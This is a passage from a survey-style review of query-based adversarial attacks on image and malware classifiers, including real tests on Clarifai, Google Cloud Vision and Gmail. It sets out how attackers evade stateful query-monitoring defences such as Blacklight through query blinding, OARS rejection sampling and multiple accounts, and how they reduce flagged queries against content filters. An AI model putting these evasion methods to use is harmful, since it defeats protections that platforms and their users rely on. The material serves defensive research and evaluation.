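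How much this helps depends on whether the substitute resembles the target. After 10,000 queries in untargeted attacks on a Swin Transformer, the mean distance was 9.9 for Sign-OPT and 9.6 for Prior-OPT with a ResNet-50 substitute. Adding ConViT, a substitute that is also a transformer, reduced it to 4.9. In targeted attacks on Inception-v4, Prior-OPT with one substitute had a smaller distance than Sign-OPT after 2,000 queries (49.8 against 65.2) but a larger one after 20,000 (19.8 against 16.3).

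### Attacks from December 2025 to September 2026

Xu and colleagues' December 2025 paper combines momentum with both ways of saving queries. ARS-OPT-S searches in fewer dimensions, and PARS-OPT uses substitute models. The table gives mean L2 distances over 1,000 ImageNet pictures, with two substitutes each for Prior-OPT and PARS-OPT.

| Attack | Inception-v4, untargeted, 2,000 queries | Inception-v4, untargeted, 10,000 | Swin, untargeted, 10,000 | Swin, targeted, 20,000 |
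|---|---|---|---|---|
| HopSkipJumpAttack | 44.5 | 11.7 | 10.6 | 12.8 |
| Sign-OPT | 48.2 | 8.8 | 9.9 | 20.0 |
| Prior-OPT | 13.4 | 3.1 | 4.9 | 18.3 |
| ARS-OPT | 46.6 | 9.3 | 7.2 | 7.0 |
| ARS-OPT-S | 25.0 | 3.9 | 4.0 | 3.8 |
| PARS-OPT | 9.9 | 3.1 | 3.2 | 6.9 |

Momentum alone did little for untargeted attacks on Inception-v4, where ARS-OPT ended slightly behind Sign-OPT. It helped much more in targeted attacks on Swin, where the version with fewer dimensions also beat the one with substitutes. Against CLIP, a model trained to match pictures with text, PARS-OPT succeeded on 78.8% of pictures within 10,000 queries, compared with 30.7% for ARS-OPT and 19.4% for Sign-OPT. Success here meant staying within an L2 distance equivalent to about 8/255 per colour value.

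*Low-Cost Hard-Label Adversarial Attack with Theoretical Foundations*, from January 2026, introduces DPAttack, which saves queries mainly by starting from a better direction. Without querying the classifier, DPAttack measures how strongly each frequency varies across the blocks of the original picture, draws noise with the same variances, and keeps only the signs. On ResNet-50, the label changed along the resulting direction at a median L∞ distance of 0.069, compared with 0.533 for RayS's all-positive start. DPAttack then flips whole runs of equal signs instead of fixed blocks, which leaves about 6,000 to 20,000 units to search on an ImageNet picture.

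In untargeted attacks with a perturbation budget of 0.05, DPAttack fooled ResNet-50 on 55% of 200 pictures within 50 queries and on 97.5% within 1,000. ADBA fooled it on 22.5% and 93.5% within the same limits. A version with a block size fixed beforehand succeeded on 20.5% within five queries. A larger CLIP model, tested on photographs of everyday objects from ObjectNet, was harder to fool, and DPAttack reached 78.5% within 1,000 queries. The attacks would need more queries under the usual ImageNet budget of 4/255, which is smaller.

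The attack in *Latent Geometric Chords for Query-Efficient Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks* (Khine, Li and colleagues, May 2026) searches the compressed code of an autoencoder, a network that shrinks a picture to a short list of numbers and rebuilds it. The rebuilt picture is slightly blurred, so the attack adds only the difference between two rebuilt pictures to the original. After 5,000 queries, the results scored above 0.99 on a similarity scale where 1 means identical. The paper credits part of the gain to a search space with up to twice as many dimensions. But for any one original, one of the two rebuilt pictures is fixed, so the differences have no more dimensions than the code does, which makes the removal of the blur a more convincing explanation.

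GuidedRay, from September 2026, handles targeted L∞ attacks, for which RayS is unsuited. On CIFAR-10 with a budget of 0.03, Yuan and colleagues report success on 31.3% of pictures within 1,000 queries and 81.0% within 5,000. Bounce, the best earlier attack in their comparison, succeeded on 69.5% within 5,000. For ImageNet they allowed changes of up to 0.2, or 51/255, which are plainly visible. Within 5,000 queries, GuidedRay succeeded on 40.2% of those pictures, HopSkipJumpAttack on 35.5%, and RayS on none.

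### Why results from different papers disagree

GuidedRay achieved its 40.2% success rate with one example picture of the target class. With 30 examples and the same budget, it achieved 77.4%. The choice of target class matters too. Yuan and colleagues pick it at random, while Xu and colleagues use the next class in the dataset's numbering. In ImageNet, many related classes, such as dog breeds, have neighbouring numbers.

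Reported results can differ widely even when the stated conditions match. For untargeted attacks on ResNet-50 with an L∞ budget of 0.05, Wang and colleagues report median query counts of 721 for RayS and 339 for the basic version of ADBA, while the DPAttack paper reports 263 and 102 in tests with up to 5,000 queries. HopSkipJumpAttack's results conflict more sharply. Chen and colleagues measured a median L∞ distance of 0.017 on ResNet-50 after 5,000 queries, so at least half of the attacks were well within 0.05. Wang and colleagues report that only 12.7% got within 0.05 after 10,000 queries. The ResNet-50 networks may have had different weights, or Wang and colleagues may have run the L2 version of the attack and measured its output in L∞.

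Average query counts can mislead because they usually leave out failed attacks. In Wang and colleagues' results on ResNet-50, RayS succeeded nearly eight times as often as HopSkipJumpAttack, yet their averages were almost the same, at 1,244 and 1,220 queries. Small test sets also add noise. In the DPAttack comparison, HopSkipJumpAttack's success rate fell from 23% to 21% when its budget rose from 3,000 to 5,000 queries, which can only be chance.

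The size of an attack's advantage also depends on the dataset. In *Simple and Efficient Hard Label Black-box Adversarial Attacks in Low Query Budget* (2020), rival attacks on MNIST could not match the proposed method even with 50 times as many queries, but on CIFAR-10 Sign-OPT matched it with five times as many.

Zheng and colleagues avoid several of these problems by running every label-only attack on the same task, untargeted L∞ attacks on ResNet-50 with ImageNet images. They plot distance against queries for these attacks but success rate against queries for score-based ones, so their curves don't directly show how many extra queries an attacker needs when scores are hidden.

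## What happened when these attacks were tried on commercial services?

In published tests, researchers have fooled commercial classifiers run by Clarifai, Google and others. Most of these tests used only a few pictures, and several had to change the pictures more than attacks on public models do. There is little evidence that real attackers use these methods, probably because easier tricks often work.

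### Clarifai and Google Cloud Vision

In 2017, Brendel and colleagues ran the Boundary Attack on two Clarifai models, one that recognised more than 500 brands and another that recognised more than 10,000 celebrities. They cropped photographs with a clearly visible logo or face, shrank them to 100 by 100 pixels, and checked that Clarifai identified them correctly. Clarifai returned confidence scores, but the attack used only the top name. It succeeded if the service gave a different name or none at all.

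The Boundary Attack paper shows five successful attacks on each Clarifai model. For a few pictures, such as those with the Shell and SAP logos, the mean squared change was around 10⁻⁷, about as small as in attacks on ImageNet networks. For most, it was between 10⁻³ and 10⁻², a typical change of 8/255 to 25/255 per colour value, which is 100 to 300 times the typical change in the first group. Some of the results had visible noise. Part of the difference may come from stopping the attacks early, because Clarifai charged for queries and a full run of the Boundary Attack takes many.

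In December 2017, Ilyas and colleagues used their partial-information method to try to make Google Cloud Vision label a photograph of two skiers as "dog", a label it had not given the original. Google didn't publish the service's list of classes, which made the attack harder than in the laboratory. The attack started from a photograph of a dog and allowed a final L∞ change of 0.1, twice the budget in their laboratory tests. The service's top label for the result was "dog", at 91%, although it still returned "snow" at 84%.

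Juuti, Atli and Asokan (2019), in *Making targeted black-box evasion attacks effective and efficient*, estimated that making this single picture took about 20,000 queries, or $26 at 2019 prices. Their own attack on the same photograph took its gradients from a set of public ImageNet models and used queries only to check the results. It needed about 500 queries, which cost $0.60.

### Transfer attacks with many substitutes

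Early transfer attacks on these services were much less reliable. Ilyas and colleagues cite a 2016 attack on Clarifai by Yanpei Liu and co-authors, who built targeted examples against several ImageNet models at once. Only 18% of those examples worked on Clarifai.

*Blackbox Attacks via Surrogate Ensemble Search* (Cai, Song and colleagues, 2022) improved on this by using the target's answers to guide the choice of substitutes. The attack gives each of 20 public models a weight and builds a picture that fools the weighted group. If the picture does not fool the target, the attack raises and lowers one model's weight, builds a new picture for each setting, and keeps the one that comes closer to fooling the target. It therefore searches over 20 numbers instead of 150,000 colour values, and every picture it sends is already a strong transfer attack. Each picture takes about 18 seconds to compute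 on a graphics card.

On Google Cloud Vision, the attack changed the top label of 91 out of 100 pictures, with an average of 2.9 queries.

| Test on Google Cloud Vision | Goal | L∞ budget | Original pictures | Queries per picture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ilyas and colleagues, December 2017 | "dog" | 0.10 | 1 | about 20,000 |
| Juuti and colleagues, May 2019 | dog-like mammal | 0.10 | 1 | about 500 |
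| Cai and colleagues, 2022 | any other top label | 0.047 | 100 | 2.9 |

The task in the last row is much easier than the other two. Google's labels overlap, and for the altered skiers the service returned both "dog" and "dog-like mammal". An attack that only swapped two such labels would count as a success. In the laboratory, Cai and colleagues also forced a chosen label on more than 95% of pictures with about three queries or fewer, but they reported no targeted test on Google's service. The method also needs a varied set of public models for the same task. Many exist for ordinary photographs, but Cai and colleagues acknowledge that this requirement could limit the method on other tasks.

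### Tests since 2025

Nasr, Fratantonio and colleagues (2025) attacked Gmail's malware filter, with Google's permission, in *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System*. Gmail has separate scanners for different file types, and a neural network called Magika helps to route each attachment to the right one. Magika reads only 1,536 bytes of a file, 512 each from the beginning, middle and end. If it mistakes a malicious PDF for another file type, the PDF goes to a scanner that is not designed to detect it.

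Google had published Magika with the same weights that Gmail was using, so this was a white-box attack on a live service. The attack used the gradient to find the most influential bytes, tried replacements for them, and kept the replacement that worked best. Changing five bytes fooled Magika about 90% of the time, but arbitrary changes can break a file. When the attack changed only bytes that don't affect how the file works, such as comments, 13 bytes were enough for 90% success across seven common formats.

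These rates are for Magika alone. Nasr and colleagues demonstrated the attack on the complete filter with one malicious PDF, which Gmail delivered to a second account of theirs. They had chosen a file that popular antivirus scanners did not detect, and altered it to fool older file-type tools as well. They also removed the ".pdf" ending, because Gmail appeared to send files with that ending straight to the PDF scanner. The file still opened normally on Ubuntu, a Linux system.

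They then tested the attack as if Google had kept the production weights secret. An attack built using one substitute model, which differed from the production model only in its random training seed, succeeded 35% of the time when it changed ten bytes. Using more substitutes brought the success rate close to that of the white-box attack. Google has since deployed a hardened version, on which a well-resourced attacker who changed 50 bytes succeeded only 20% of the time.

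Researchers have also applied label-only attacks to tabular data, such as the records banks use to detect card fraud, though this evidence comes from the laboratory. In *Boundary on the Table*, Kazoom, Ratzabi and colleagues (2025) report success rates above 90% on models ranging from decision trees to language models, with few queries per record. Their attack ranks the table's columns by SHAP values, which estimate how much each column contributes to a prediction. Computing them usually takes many evaluations of the model, so an outsider would need extra queries or a good substitute.

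### What a deployed system adds

A laboratory attack usually sends its pictures straight to the network, whereas a service first processes them in ways the attacker may not know. The most common step is resizing, because many networks accept only one size, often 224 by 224 pixels. Resizing a picture of 1,000 by 1,000 pixels to that size reduces its 3 million colour values to 150,528. About 95% of a random change to the large picture, measured by squared length, therefore disappears before it reaches the network. The lost part makes the change larger but cannot affect the label, and the same is true of changes at the edges if the service also crops the picture. An attacker who works out the size and the resizing method can avoid this by searching only among changes that survive. *Preprocessors Matter!*, a 2022 paper by Sitawarin, Tramèr and Carlini, studies this problem.

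Many published success rates leave out preprocessing. *Towards Evaluating Transfer-based Attacks Systematically, Practically, and Fairly* (2023) found that earlier studies often fed adversarial examples directly into the target, and that the attacks did worse once the usual resizing and cropping were restored. *MissClick* (2026), which attacks models that find the right place to click on a screenshot, found that either JPEG compression or a slight blur alone reduced the success of untargeted attacks from 75% to below 21% on one model and from 73% to below 17% on another. The attack did not account for this processing, so these results are weak evidence of how well an attack that did would work.

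Preprocessing can also give the attacker a new target. *On the Detection of Image-Scaling Attacks in Machine Learning* (2023) describes attacks in which the attacker alters a large picture so that it looks the same to a person but turns into a different picture when the service shrinks it. The system then mislabels the large picture even though the network labels the small one correctly.

Services also change their models. By March 2019, the altered skiers no longer fooled Google Cloud Vision. Juuti and colleagues needed about 400 queries in January 2019 for a change of 0.05, but by May they needed about 500, even with a change twice as large. An example that an attacker has paid to find may therefore soon stop working.

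A large platform has further layers of protection around the classifier. *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* (Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues, 2022) describes four layers at Facebook. The first looks for automated behaviour, which by itself stops attacks that send many queries in a short time. The second checks whether the account is fake or stolen, the third looks for unusual activity, and the fourth uses classifiers to examine the content. A blocked user usually can't tell which layer was responsible, and the same post may get different responses at different times. The label-only attacks described earlier assume instead that every answer comes from one classifier and depends only on the picture.

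### Why some queries cost more than others

Papers on black-box attacks usually count every query equally. Debenedetti, Carlini and Tramèr (2023), in *Evading Black-box Classifiers Without Breaking Eggs*, argue that this is wrong for systems that filter out bad content. Uploading a harmless picture costs the user almost nothing, but uploading one that the filter flags can lead to a suspended account. They write the attacker's cost as

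$$Q_{\text{total}} \cdot c_0 + Q_{\text{flagged}} \cdot c_{\text{flagged}},$$

where $Q_{\text{total}}$ counts all queries, $Q_{\text{flagged}}$ counts those that the filter flags, $c_0$ is the basic cost of any query, and $c_{\text{flagged}}$ is the much larger extra cost of being flagged.

They guessed from platforms' published rules that a flagged query is 1,000 to 10,000 times as damaging to an attacker as an ordinary one. Meta blocked an account from posting for a day after seven violations and for 30 days after ten. Facebook allowed up to 1,000 photographs in an album, and Twitter allowed 2,400 posts a day.

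Existing label-only attacks do badly when judged by how many of their queries are flagged. In ImageNet tests that treated a picture's original label as "bad content", every attack had at least half of its queries flagged. The share was 50% to 54% for HopSkipJumpAttack, 74% for RayS and 84% for the Boundary Attack.

Some of these flagged queries are avoidable. Many attacks use binary search to measure the distance to the decision boundary, and about half of its queries land on the flagged side. Suppose the line from the original picture to one that passes the filter is divided into 1,000 intervals. Binary search finds the boundary with ten queries, of which about five are flagged. The attacker can instead start at the picture that passes and move one interval at a time towards the original, stopping at the first flagged query. This line search takes up to 1,000 queries, but only one is flagged.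 A compromise is to take up to about 32 large steps, stop at the first flagged query, and then search the last large step in small ones. This takes at most about 64 queries, two of them flagged.

RayS can save even more, because it only has to check that a new direction is better than the old one. The redesigned version stops searching once the distance has fallen by 10%, often before the filter has flagged anything.

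This does not help with queries that test a random direction from a point on the boundary. About half of them are flagged, and the attacker can't know in advance which ones. HopSkipJumpAttack spends over 90% of its queries this way. Debenedetti and colleagues therefore replaced these tests with full distance measurements. These give more information per flagged query but take far more queries in total.

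The table shows the median number of queries needed to reach an L∞ distance of 8/255 or an L2 distance of 10 on ImageNet. Most of the figures for the redesigned attacks are approximate, calculated from the ratios that Debenedetti and colleagues report.

| Attack | Original: flagged | Original: total | Redesigned: flagged | Redesigned: total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RayS (L∞), line search | 244 | 328 | 103 | 390 |
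| RayS (L∞), two-stage search | 244 | 328 | 138 | 215 |
| Opt (L2), line search | 4,975 | 9,731 | 686 | 1.7 million |
| Opt (L2), two-stage search | 4,975 | 9,731 | 1,220 | 23,000 |
| HopSkipJumpAttack (L2), line search | 953 | 1,752 | 610 | 1.1 million |

For RayS, the redesign is an improvement at almost any price for flagged queries, and the two-stage version also uses fewer queries in total. For HopSkipJumpAttack, the redesign avoids about 340 flagged queries but requires 1.1 million extra ordinary ones. That is worthwhile only if a flagged query costs at least 3,300 times as much as an ordinary one, which is within the estimated range but far from certain. Debenedetti and colleagues think L2 attacks of this kind may not be cost-effective against real systems.

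They also tested RayS on a commercial detector of indecent images, using 200 pictures, where earlier label-only tests on commercial services had used three to five. The detector accepted only ordinary image files, so RayS had to measure distance in steps of 1/255, about four times as coarse as its usual 0.001. The median change was 32/255, which is noticeable but leaves the content recognisable. To reach it, the original attack needed 225 queries, of which 172 were flagged, while the redesigned one needed 311, of which 79 were flagged. If each account were allowed seven violations, the original attack would need 25 accounts per picture and the redesigned one 12. The service did not actually penalise flagged queries, and it charged the same for every query.

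Transfer attacks avoid the problem of flagged queries because they need no queries before the final attempt. The ensemble attack on Google Cloud Vision comes close, because an attack that succeeds on its third query can have had at most two earlier queries flagged.

### Do real attackers use these methods?

Even 12 accounts is a lot of effort for one picture if a simpler trick would get it through. Apruzzese and colleagues, several of whom work in industry, argue that this is why real attackers seldom compute gradients. They searched the AI Incident Database, which then held more than 1,600 reports of AI failures, and found two results for "evasion" and six for "adversarial machine learning". In slides for a later talk, Apruzzese said they had found no evidence of a real incident caused by adversarial examples.

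They then examined the logs of a commercial detector of phishing pages, which are fake websites that steal passwords. The detector relied on image classifiers, and in July 2022 it gave uncertain results for 9,174 pages that imitated the 40 most targeted websites. Two of them went through about 4,600 of these pages until they had found 100 that might be adversarial examples. The attackers had used simple tricks on those pages. They altered the style of the company's name on 25 pages, blurred the logo on 23, used cropping on 20, and left the company's name out on 16.

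The study shows that attackers try to evade image classifiers, and that crude methods can at least confuse them. It is weaker evidence that no attackers use gradients. Apruzzese and colleagues admit that they can't prove how an attacker made a given page. The sample also included only pages that left the detector uncertain. A successful optimisation-based attack can make a classifier confidently wrong, in which case the page would have passed without review.

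In a 2021 contest, teams had to alter the code of ten phishing pages so that they looked the same but got past seven detectors, which returned a score for each query. Four teams got every page past every detector, using 320, 343, 608 and 9,982 queries. The winners, two scientists from Kaspersky, had planned to copy the detectors with substitute models but decided this would take too many queries. They instead used their knowledge of HTML to alter the pages, and made their last submission on day 42. The team with 608 queries was one person, who finished in 12 days. The query counts therefore leave out much of the skilled work behind these attacks.

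The same doubts are common in research on network intrusion detection, where software looks for attacks in a company's traffic. *Evasion Adversarial Attacks Remain Impractical Against ML-based Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (2023) stresses that these systems keep changing. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) adds that outsiders are not meant to query the systems, and that the measurements the systems use are too closely linked for an attacker to change one at a time. Both papers cite Apruzzese and co-authors on how real attackers behave, so they add little independent evidence on that point.

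Nasr and colleagues agree that there are very few known cases of gradient-based attacks causing harm on a production system. They present Gmail as an exception because the gradient-based attack was easier than the alternative. Disguising malware from a specialised scanner is laborious, whereas misleading the file-type classifier took a standard algorithm and changes to a few bytes. The attack was this easy because the classifier's weights were published, and Gmail no longer uses those weights.

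## Can a service stop query attacks by recording queries or randomising answers?

A service can make query attacks harder. Recording queries has stopped many standard attacks, but attackers broke the first defences of this kind by adapting to them, and later ones have been tested against few attacks designed to beat them. Randomising answers hinders attackers who use the classifier's scores but does little against those who need only its labels.

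A classifier on its own keeps no record of earlier inputs, but a service can store past queries and compare each new one with them. It can also refuse to answer, close an account or give a false answer. A stateful defence uses the record of past queries to detect the many near-identical images sent in a query attack.

### Closing accounts that send similar pictures

Chen, Carlini and Wagner (2019), in *Stateful Detection of Black-Box Adversarial Attacks*, proposed the first stateful defence against adversarial examples. It keeps a separate record for each account and handles a query as follows:

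1. A neural network called the similarity encoder turns the picture into a code of 256 numbers.
2. The defence measures the distance from this code to the codes of the account's earlier queries and averages the 50 smallest distances.
3. If the average is below a threshold, the service closes the account.

The defence uses an encoder because distances between pixels are easy to manipulate. Shifting a picture slightly to one side changes most of its colour values, although a person sees the same picture. Chen and colleagues trained the encoder on pairs of pictures to minimise

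$$\|e_1 - e_1'\|^2 + \max\left(0,\; m^2 - \|e_2 - e_3\|^2\right).$$

Here $e_1$ and $e_1'$ are the codes of a picture and a rotated, shifted or brightened copy, while $e_2$ and $e_3$ are the codes of two different pictures. The first term pulls the codes of the picture and its copy together, and the second pushes the codes of different pictures apart until they are a distance $m$ apart.

They set the threshold to flag 0.1% of the CIFAR-10 training pictures if someone sent them all in random order. They acknowledge that a real service may need a lower rate. If false alarms were independent, an honest customer who sent 1,000 pictures would have a 63% chance of losing the account.

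An unmodified targeted label-only NES attack triggered an average of 6,377 detections per adversarial example, and an unmodified Boundary Attack triggered 288. Both attacks eventually succeeded on every picture, so the only protection was the cost of opening that many accounts. Both triggered one detection per 51 queries, the highest rate the rule allows, because it needs 50 earlier queries for comparison. The number of accounts an attacker needs therefore depends almost entirely on the number of queries, and an attack that finishes within 50 queries goes undetected.

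### Query blinding

Chen and colleagues also designed an attack, called query blinding, on their own defence. The attacker alters each picture before sending it, for instance by changing its brightness, so that it no longer resembles the earlier queries but should still get the same label. A larger alteration hides the query better but makes the answer less informative about the original picture.

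With random changes in brightness, NES succeeded on 55% of pictures and triggered 264 detections per success. The best version of the attack used a neural network trained to produce varied alterations that keep the label. It succeeded on 76% of pictures, with 97 detections per success. When the defence compared pixels instead of the encoder's codes, the same attack triggered only 12.

An attacker with only one account could wait for old queries to drop out of the record. Chen and colleagues calculated that if the service kept queries for 100 hours, avoiding those 97 detections this way would take more than a year. If the service kept the last 10,000 queries, the attacker could push old ones out by submitting unrelated pictures, at a cost of about $1,500 per adversarial example. Without the defence, their best attack cost about $20.

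They also saw that an attacker can infer from a ban that the last query was too similar to earlier ones. They estimated that the attacker would need thousands of accounts to learn the secret encoder this way, and suggested delaying bans to reveal less.

### Blacklight's fingerprints

All these costs depend on accounts being hard to get. Blacklight, a defence from 2022, assumes that an attacker can open as many as needed. *Stateful Defenses for Machine Learning Models Are Not Yet Secure* (Feng, Fawaz and colleagues, 2023) explains that Blacklight keeps one record for all customers and rejects suspicious queries instead of closing accounts.

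Blacklight compares fingerprints instead of codes from a neural network. It sorts the colour values into bins 50 units wide, so that 120 and 125 both fall in the bin from 100 to 149. It then slides a window of 20 or 50 values across the picture and computes a hash of each window, a short string that is the same for identical contents and completely different otherwise. It keeps 50 of these hashes as the picture's fingerprint, and by default rejects a query if about half of its hashes match those of an earlier query. Small changes leave most values in their bins, so many hashes stay the same. Hash lookups are also fast enough to search a very large record of past queries.

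In Feng and colleagues' tests, Blacklight stopped all six unmodified attacks on all three image datasets. Query blinding mostly failed to evade Blacklight, though it helped the Square Attack succeed on 14% to 33% of pictures.

The fingerprints have their own weakness, because a single value that leaves its bin changes the hash of the whole window. Lee, Fang and Chang (2026), in *Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks*, showed that changing a few scattered values can therefore stop Blacklight from matching two similar pictures. They added such changes to the Boundary Attack's queries and evaded detection with little probing of the defence.

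### Using rejections as information

Feng and colleagues found a more general way to evade these defences, called Oracle-guided Adaptive Rejection Sampling (OARS). The attacker needs to learn only how different two queries must be for the service to answer both, and can work this out from rejections without learning the encoder or the fingerprints. The attacker tries wider and narrower noise, settles on the narrowest that the service rarely rejects, and then runs an ordinary attack with it. If the service still rejects a query, the attacker draws another at random. The attacker chooses the length of the attack's steps and the precision of its boundary search in the same way.

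They tested four defences. PIHA works much like Blacklight but computes its fingerprints from a blurred image. IIoT-SDA protects a malware classifier, using an encoder and a separate record for each account. The table shows the best attack's success rate on each dataset, with a limit of 100,000 queries.

| Defence | Response | Best unmodified attack | Best attack with OARS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blacklight | rejects the query | 0% | 99–100% |
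| PIHA | rejects the query | 28–39% | 99–100% |
| IIoT-SDA | rejects the query | 91% | 100% |
| Chen and colleagues, 2019 | closes the account | 100%, with several accounts | not needed |

Some combinations did much worse than the best. For example, the OARS version of the Boundary Attack succeeded on only 38% of ImageNet pictures against Blacklight. On CIFAR-10, NES needed about 1,540 queries against Blacklight, compared with about 900 against an undefended model. Feng and colleagues put the extra cost at less than $1 to about $18 per picture, which is small for an attacker with one valuable picture.

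Ordinary attacks defeated the 2019 defence when spread over several accounts. The Square Attack needed 67 queries and two accounts, SurFree 146 queries and three accounts, and HopSkipJumpAttack 1,063 queries and 21 accounts. The ratio was again close to one account per 51 queries. Attacks had become more efficient since 2019, although the comparison is not exact, because the Square Attack uses the classifier's scores and both it and SurFree were untargeted.

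Making Blacklight stricter did not stop the OARS attacks. When Feng and colleagues raised its threshold from 0.5 to 0.7, the share of legitimate images it rejected rose from 0.2% to 0.9%, yet every OARS attack still succeeded more than 63% of the time. When Blacklight was combined with PIHA, the best attack still succeeded 95% of the time.

### Why catching more attacks means more false alarms

Hooda, Mangaokar and colleagues (2023), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off for Stateful Defenses against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks*, put this trade-off into mathematical form. In the simplest version of their model, a picture is a single number, and each honest picture lies near a different whole number. The defence rounds every query and flags it if an earlier query rounded to the same value. The attacker adds normally distributed noise with standard deviation $\beta$. The share of attack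 queries detected, $\alpha_{det}$, and the share of honest queries that cause false alarms, $\alpha_{fp}$, then satisfy

$$\alpha_{det} \le 1 - 2\left(1 - \Phi\left(\tfrac{1}{2\beta}\right)\right)(1 - \alpha_{fp}),$$

where $\Phi(z)$ is the probability that a standard normal variable is below $z$. The factor $2(1-\Phi)$ is the chance that the noise exceeds one half and so changes the rounded value of a picture that started exactly on a whole number, the hardest place to escape from. With false alarms at 0.1%, the defence can detect at most 95% of queries if $\beta$ is 0.25, 68% if it is 0.5, and 38% if it is 1. Allowing 10% false alarms raises the middle figure only to 71%.

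Requiring an exact match rarely works when a picture has many values. If $\beta$ is 0.25 and a picture has 100 values, the chance that all of them keep their rounded value is about 1%. The formula Hooda and colleagues print for this case is valid but overstates how well the defence works, because it counts a query as escaping only if every value changes. Blacklight avoids this problem by comparing many small windows and requiring only some of them to match.

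Their second theorem covers any encoder that stretches the distance between two pictures by a factor between $K_L$ and $K_U$. If $M$ is the average distance between two honest pictures, a defence with false-alarm rate $\alpha_{fp}$ cannot detect noise longer than

$$\frac{K_U}{K_L} \cdot \frac{M}{1 - \alpha_{fp}}.$$

This limit is too loose to help choose a threshold. Since $K_U$ is at least as large as $K_L$, the limit only rules out detecting noise longer than the average distance between two unrelated pictures, and noise that large would ruin the picture anyway.

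Hooda and colleagues tested Blacklight's and PIHA's fingerprints on up to a million legitimate images, and every threshold that caught more attack queries also flagged more of these images. When attackers added wider noise to their queries, the trade-off became worse for the defender, but the attackers' gradient estimates also became less accurate. The OARS attack therefore searches for the narrowest noise that avoids detection.

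### Looking at the whole sequence

Three later defences look for patterns across many queries, because OARS can keep any two queries far enough apart but still has to send many of them.

The defence in *Query Provenance Analysis* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) links each new query to the most similar earlier one if their similarity exceeds a low threshold. An attack's queries gradually form a large, tree-like group, while honest users' queries form small, scattered ones. It adds up the similarities within each group and passes groups with unusually high totals to a neural network, which classifies them by their shape. The defence uses one record for all customers, so it does not need to identify which accounts belong to the same attacker.

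Against unmodified attacks, the defence detected 96% of attack queries on average, with false alarms on 0.04% of honest ones, and took about 20 queries to detect an attack. OARS attacks succeeded against it 4.08% of the time, compared with 77.63% against Blacklight and 87.72% against PIHA. The highest success rate was 20%, for the Square Attack on CIFAR-10, because that attack succeeded within ten queries on some pictures. The defence also raised fewer false alarms when honest customers sent similar pictures. On frames from videos of faces, it wrongly flagged 0.23% of queries, compared with 31.68% for Blacklight.

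OARS ran against the live defence in these tests, so it could react to rejections. But it was designed to find the distance at which two queries count as similar, and Li and colleagues report no attack designed to disguise the network. They consider an attacker who sends 20 queries a day and waits for the daily reset of the record. They estimate that an attack would take 333 days, assuming an average of 6,721 queries. Against an undefended ResNet-50, DPAttack succeeded within 50 queries more than half the time, and sending 50 queries at the same pace would take three days.

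*Mind the Gap*, presented at the computer-vision conference CVPR in 2025, analyses how each query differs from the one before. Suppose an attack adds independent random directions $u_1$, $u_2$ and $u_3$, each of length 1, to the same picture. In a space with thousands of dimensions, such directions are almost at right angles to one another. The two successive changes are $u_2 - u_1$ and $u_3 - u_2$, and the cosine of the angle between them is therefore

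$$\frac{(u_2 - u_1)\cdot(u_3 - u_2)}{\|u_2 - u_1\|\,\|u_3 - u_2\|} \approx \frac{-1}{\sqrt{2}\cdot\sqrt{2}} = -0.5.$$

HopSkipJumpAttack repeatedly produces this value. NES, which sends its noise in opposite pairs, produces about −0.71. Unrelated CIFAR-10 pictures also average close to −0.5, but their values vary widely, with a standard deviation of about 0.39. The defence collects these cosines in a histogram, and a small neural network decides whether the histogram comes from an attack.

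An attacker can disturb the pattern by mixing harmless pictures into the queries. To counter this, the defence first groups queries by the outlines they contain, and it still detected about 99% or more of such attacks. In principle, grouping by content also lets it follow an attack across accounts.

The paper also tests attacks designed against this defence. Detection stayed above 99% when the attacker varied the strength of the noise. When the attacker shifted the average of the noise instead, detection was 100% for shifts of up to 0.24 of the picture's range of values. The paper does not report full detection at a shift of 0.30, where HopSkipJumpAttack still succeeded on 61.54% of pictures. An attacker who accepts a lower success rate may therefore be able to avoid detection.

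The third defence, by Lee and colleagues, looks for similar pictures and also checks how their scores change from one query to the next. An attacker chooses each query in light of earlier answers, so the score of the original class tends to drift. The defence applies the Ljung-Box test, a standard statistical check of whether the values in a series depend on earlier ones, to the scores from groups of at least 15 similar queries. It uses the scores internally, so it works even if the service hides them from customers.

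This defence detected 98% to 100% of attack queries. It flagged no honest queries on CIFAR-10, but on ImageNet it flagged an average of 6% and a maximum of 9%, compared with an average of 42% for Blacklight. These false-alarm rates are much higher than those in other papers because the honest queries included many similar stills from fixed cameras. In a separate test with 100 sequences of successive stills, the new defence flagged none and Blacklight flagged nearly all.

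Lee and colleagues tested OARS against only the first stage of the new defence, which compares pictures, and OARS never succeeded within 50,000 queries. But their OARS attacks also failed completely against Blacklight on CIFAR-10, where Feng and colleagues had succeeded on 82% of pictures with HopSkipJumpAttack and 98% with the Boundary Attack. Their result is therefore weak evidence that the new defence can withstand OARS.

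| Defence | Needs linked accounts? | Attacks that took the defence into account |
|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues, 2019 | yes | query blinding, later ordinary attacks over several accounts |
| Blacklight, 2022 | no | query blinding, later OARS |
| Li and colleagues, 2024 | no | query blinding and OARS, none aimed at its network |
| *Mind the Gap*, 2025 | not in principle | noise with varying strength or average |
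| Lee and colleagues, 2026 | no | OARS, against the first stage only |

Attacks keep needing fewer queries. *Low-Cost Hard-Label Adversarial Attack with Theoretical Foundations* introduced DPAttack and reports that Blacklight detected none of its attacks. The tests of the three later defences did not include DPAttack. The ensemble attack on Google Cloud Vision is even harder for all of these defences to detect, because it needed an average of 2.9 queries per picture and they need about 15 or more to recognise a pattern.

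To counter pure transfer attacks, which send no earlier queries, Chen and colleagues proposed combining their defence with training on adversarial examples built against other models. In their test, this reduced the success rate of one simple transfer attack from 73.8% to 14.4% but raised the error rate on unaltered pictures from 7.8% to 14.6%.

### Hiding scores and adding noise

A service can also make its answers less useful to attackers. The simplest way is to return only the label, but this also denies honest customers the scores and protects less now that label-only attacks need fewer queries.

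A service can also distort the scores while keeping the label. Feng and colleagues mention a method called Adversarial Attack on Attackers, which changes the scores so that an attacker who follows them moves away from an adversarial example. *Random Logit Scaling* multiplies the logits by a random factor. Both methods leave the top class unchanged, so neither has to reduce clean accuracy, but neither affects a label-only attack.

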